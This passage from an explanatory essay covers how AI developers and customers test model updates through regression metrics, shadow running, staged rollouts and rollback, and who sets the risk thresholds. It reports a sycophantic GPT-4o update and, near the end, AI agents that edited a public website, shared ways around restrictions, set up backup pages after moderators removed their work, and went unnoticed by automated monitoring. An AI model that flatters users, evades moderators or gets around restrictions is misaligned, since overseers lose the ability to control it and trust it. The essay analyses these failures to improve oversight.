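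D can also be above zero when nothing has changed, because a model's outputs are partly random. If a model refuses a borderline request half the time, two runs of the same version will differ on it half the time. The developer should therefore first measure this noise by comparing the old version with itself, much as Kaplan did.

D does not detect changes in what an answer contains. If the old version gives frank advice and the new one flatters the user, both responses count as answers and D is zero. The GPT-4o update could have passed such a test. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend also scoring the content of answers. The comparison also cannot detect a change in users, because both versions receive the same requests. *RADE* is a conceptual paper, so it provides no experimental evidence that D catches dangerous updates.

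Companies that buy access to a model can run similar tests themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests that each company write down its requirements, group its tests by risk, and block any update that misses the limit for any group. In the paper's example, a coding assistant has to pass more than 95% of its tests on complex database code, format all its structured data correctly, and produce no security violations. Separate limits prevent an improvement in one area from hiding a failure in another.

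Their trial used 25 prompts and seven Claude models, with three to five runs per prompt. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable across models, while structured data changed more. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in extra information that a customer's software might not be built to handle. This is modest evidence that grouping the tests helps, because one overall score could have hidden the difference.

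The trial is less convincing about silent updates. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day but failed a check for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues think this suggests a change in the provider's infrastructure. But a model that makes this mistake one time in five would complete five runs without making it 33% of the time, so chance could easily explain the result.

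Strict limits are also hard to enforce with only a few runs. Five runs without a security violation show only that the violation rate is below about 45%, with 95% confidence. To show that it is below 1%, a company would need about 300 clean runs. The researchers acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition, and they leave open how many runs are needed. A customer can block an update only if the provider still offers the old version. If the provider doesn't announce an update, testing can begin only after the change has reached users.

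### From shadow running to full release

The next step is to try the new version on live traffic. In shadow running, it receives copies of real requests, but users see only the old version's answers. This can show whether current use differs from the test data and whether the monitor's threshold still works. If an update raises a probe's scores on harmless requests, as in Shire and Kim's experiments, developers will see more false flags before the update reaches anyone.

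The evidence for shadow running as a safety measure is mostly indirect. Duan found faults by running two versions on the same prompts, as did Shire and Kim, but both studies used stored prompts rather than live traffic. Shadow running also cannot show how people respond to the new answers, because users never see them. With agents, the developer has to simulate the tools, or the second copy might send another email or delete a file. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment as a method, alongside fixed evaluations, monitoring of training and internal use, and audits that search for bad behaviour.

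In a staged rollout, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Take the service with a million interactions a week, and suppose that an update raises the rate of harmful outputs to 3 per thousand. If reviewers need a week to label the outputs, the size of the first stage determines how much harm occurs before they can respond:

| Share of traffic | Interactions in a week | Harmful outputs | Chance of at least one one-in-a-million event |
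|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10,000 | 30 | 1% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 300 | 10% |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 63% |

A small first stage of a rollout limits the damage from common failures, but it will almost certainly miss very rare ones. It can catch changes in the model or harness and, unlike shadow running, changes in how users react. But the first users may not be typical. Staff may give an agent different work than customers do, and attackers may not have access yet.

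OpenAI's experience provides some evidence that staged use works. The company gave staff limited access to an unreleased model, and monitoring it exposed behaviour that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations, and then restored access. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it was a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular system for further testing. Mowshowitz worries that a developer may keep fixing individual symptoms without finding the underlying problem, so that its new evaluations catch the old symptoms but miss the next one.

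Trials on small groups have also clearly failed. OpenAI tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Anthropic's canary groups, which receive changes first, did not reveal its infrastructure faults in 2025. A trial helps only if the developer measures the right thing and the fault shows up within the group.

A waiting period between stages gives slow problems time to appear. It should last at least as long as the slowest important signal takes to arrive. If labels take a week, a developer that moves to the next stage after two days is deciding without them. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning appeared only after a user left a session idle for more than an hour, so a one-hour trial could not have found it. Waiting also helps reveal sycophancy or dependence that builds up over many conversations, but there is little published evidence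 on how long a developer should wait.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company confines models to isolated environments. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For external use, it adds protection against misuse. These stages address changes in setting as well as in the model, because each one gives the model access to more people or systems.

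Rollback, or restoring the previous version, is useful when tests and monitors have failed to catch a problem in time. It can reverse a change to the model or harness even if nobody has found the cause, but it cannot undo a change in users or attackers, or recover data that an agent has leaked. Rollback has worked in practice. Returning to the old GPT-4o took about 24 hours, and Anthropic reversed several faulty changes. The developer has to keep the old model, prompt, probes and thresholds together, because an old model with a new probe is another untested combination.

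### Cost, delay and control over the thresholds

These practices are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, although this varies widely between tasks. Checking everything with a monitor as capable as the model would cost far more. OpenAI also had to do substantial engineering work, and a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation tasks were still paused in mid-August.

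The Next Web questions what this money buys. It notes that OpenAI's monitoring did not reveal a two-month campaign in which agents edited a public website, shared ways around restrictions and set up backup pages when moderators removed their work. Anthropic found its own incidents by auditing 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's first disclosure. The Next Web concludes that manual audits and outside researchers found the agents' breakouts, while automated detection found none. One automated tool did flag unusual network activity from OpenAI's agents in June, but the criticism is still a good reason to keep paying for audits as well as monitors.

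Abbas and colleagues point out that a system near the limit of its computing capacity may respond to heavy demand by shortening the context or disabling a verifier. A sudden rise in use could then weaken or remove monitoring just as the traffic becomes unfamiliar. Developers can avoid this by reserving enough capacity for monitoring and slowing the service before the monitor shuts off.

A company finds it harder to justify a delay when its competitors are about to release their own models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both decisions may have been reasonable, because the companies had different models and safeguards, but each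 company decided for itself whether to pause.

Developers can reduce the delay by matching the test to the change. Correcting a typo in a prompt may need only an automated regression test, while a new model with internet access needs the full process. Choosing the test requires care, because even a routine server change contributed to one of Claude's worst periods in 2025. Running a short automated test on every change, and longer tests on changes that add abilities or access, would avoid relying entirely on guesses about which updates are harmless.

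The most serious objection is that developers set, and can rewrite, the thresholds that determine when they must spend more or slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework while applying it to Astra. Outsiders cannot assume that future thresholds will be as strict as the current ones. A revision may still be an improvement, and OpenAI says it wants the new version to cover training and internal use better.

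Abbas and colleagues argue that operators should not set these limits alone, because looser limits make more deployments look acceptable. They suggest a role for regulators, independent reviewers and the people who bear the risk, and want operators to publish the limits and the reasons for them. Another proposal is for AI companies to create internal audit teams to check whether the rest of the company follows its own rules. Such a team could have asked why OpenAI's monitor did not cover its cyber evaluations, but it would still work for the developer.

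Under the 1996 Basel rule, banks built their own risk models, but supervisors decided how many losses beyond a model's forecast would put it in the red zone. Under the European code and California law, by contrast, the developer proposes the level of risk at which it has to act. The code gives the AI Office a report to examine, and California can fine a large developer that does not follow its own framework.
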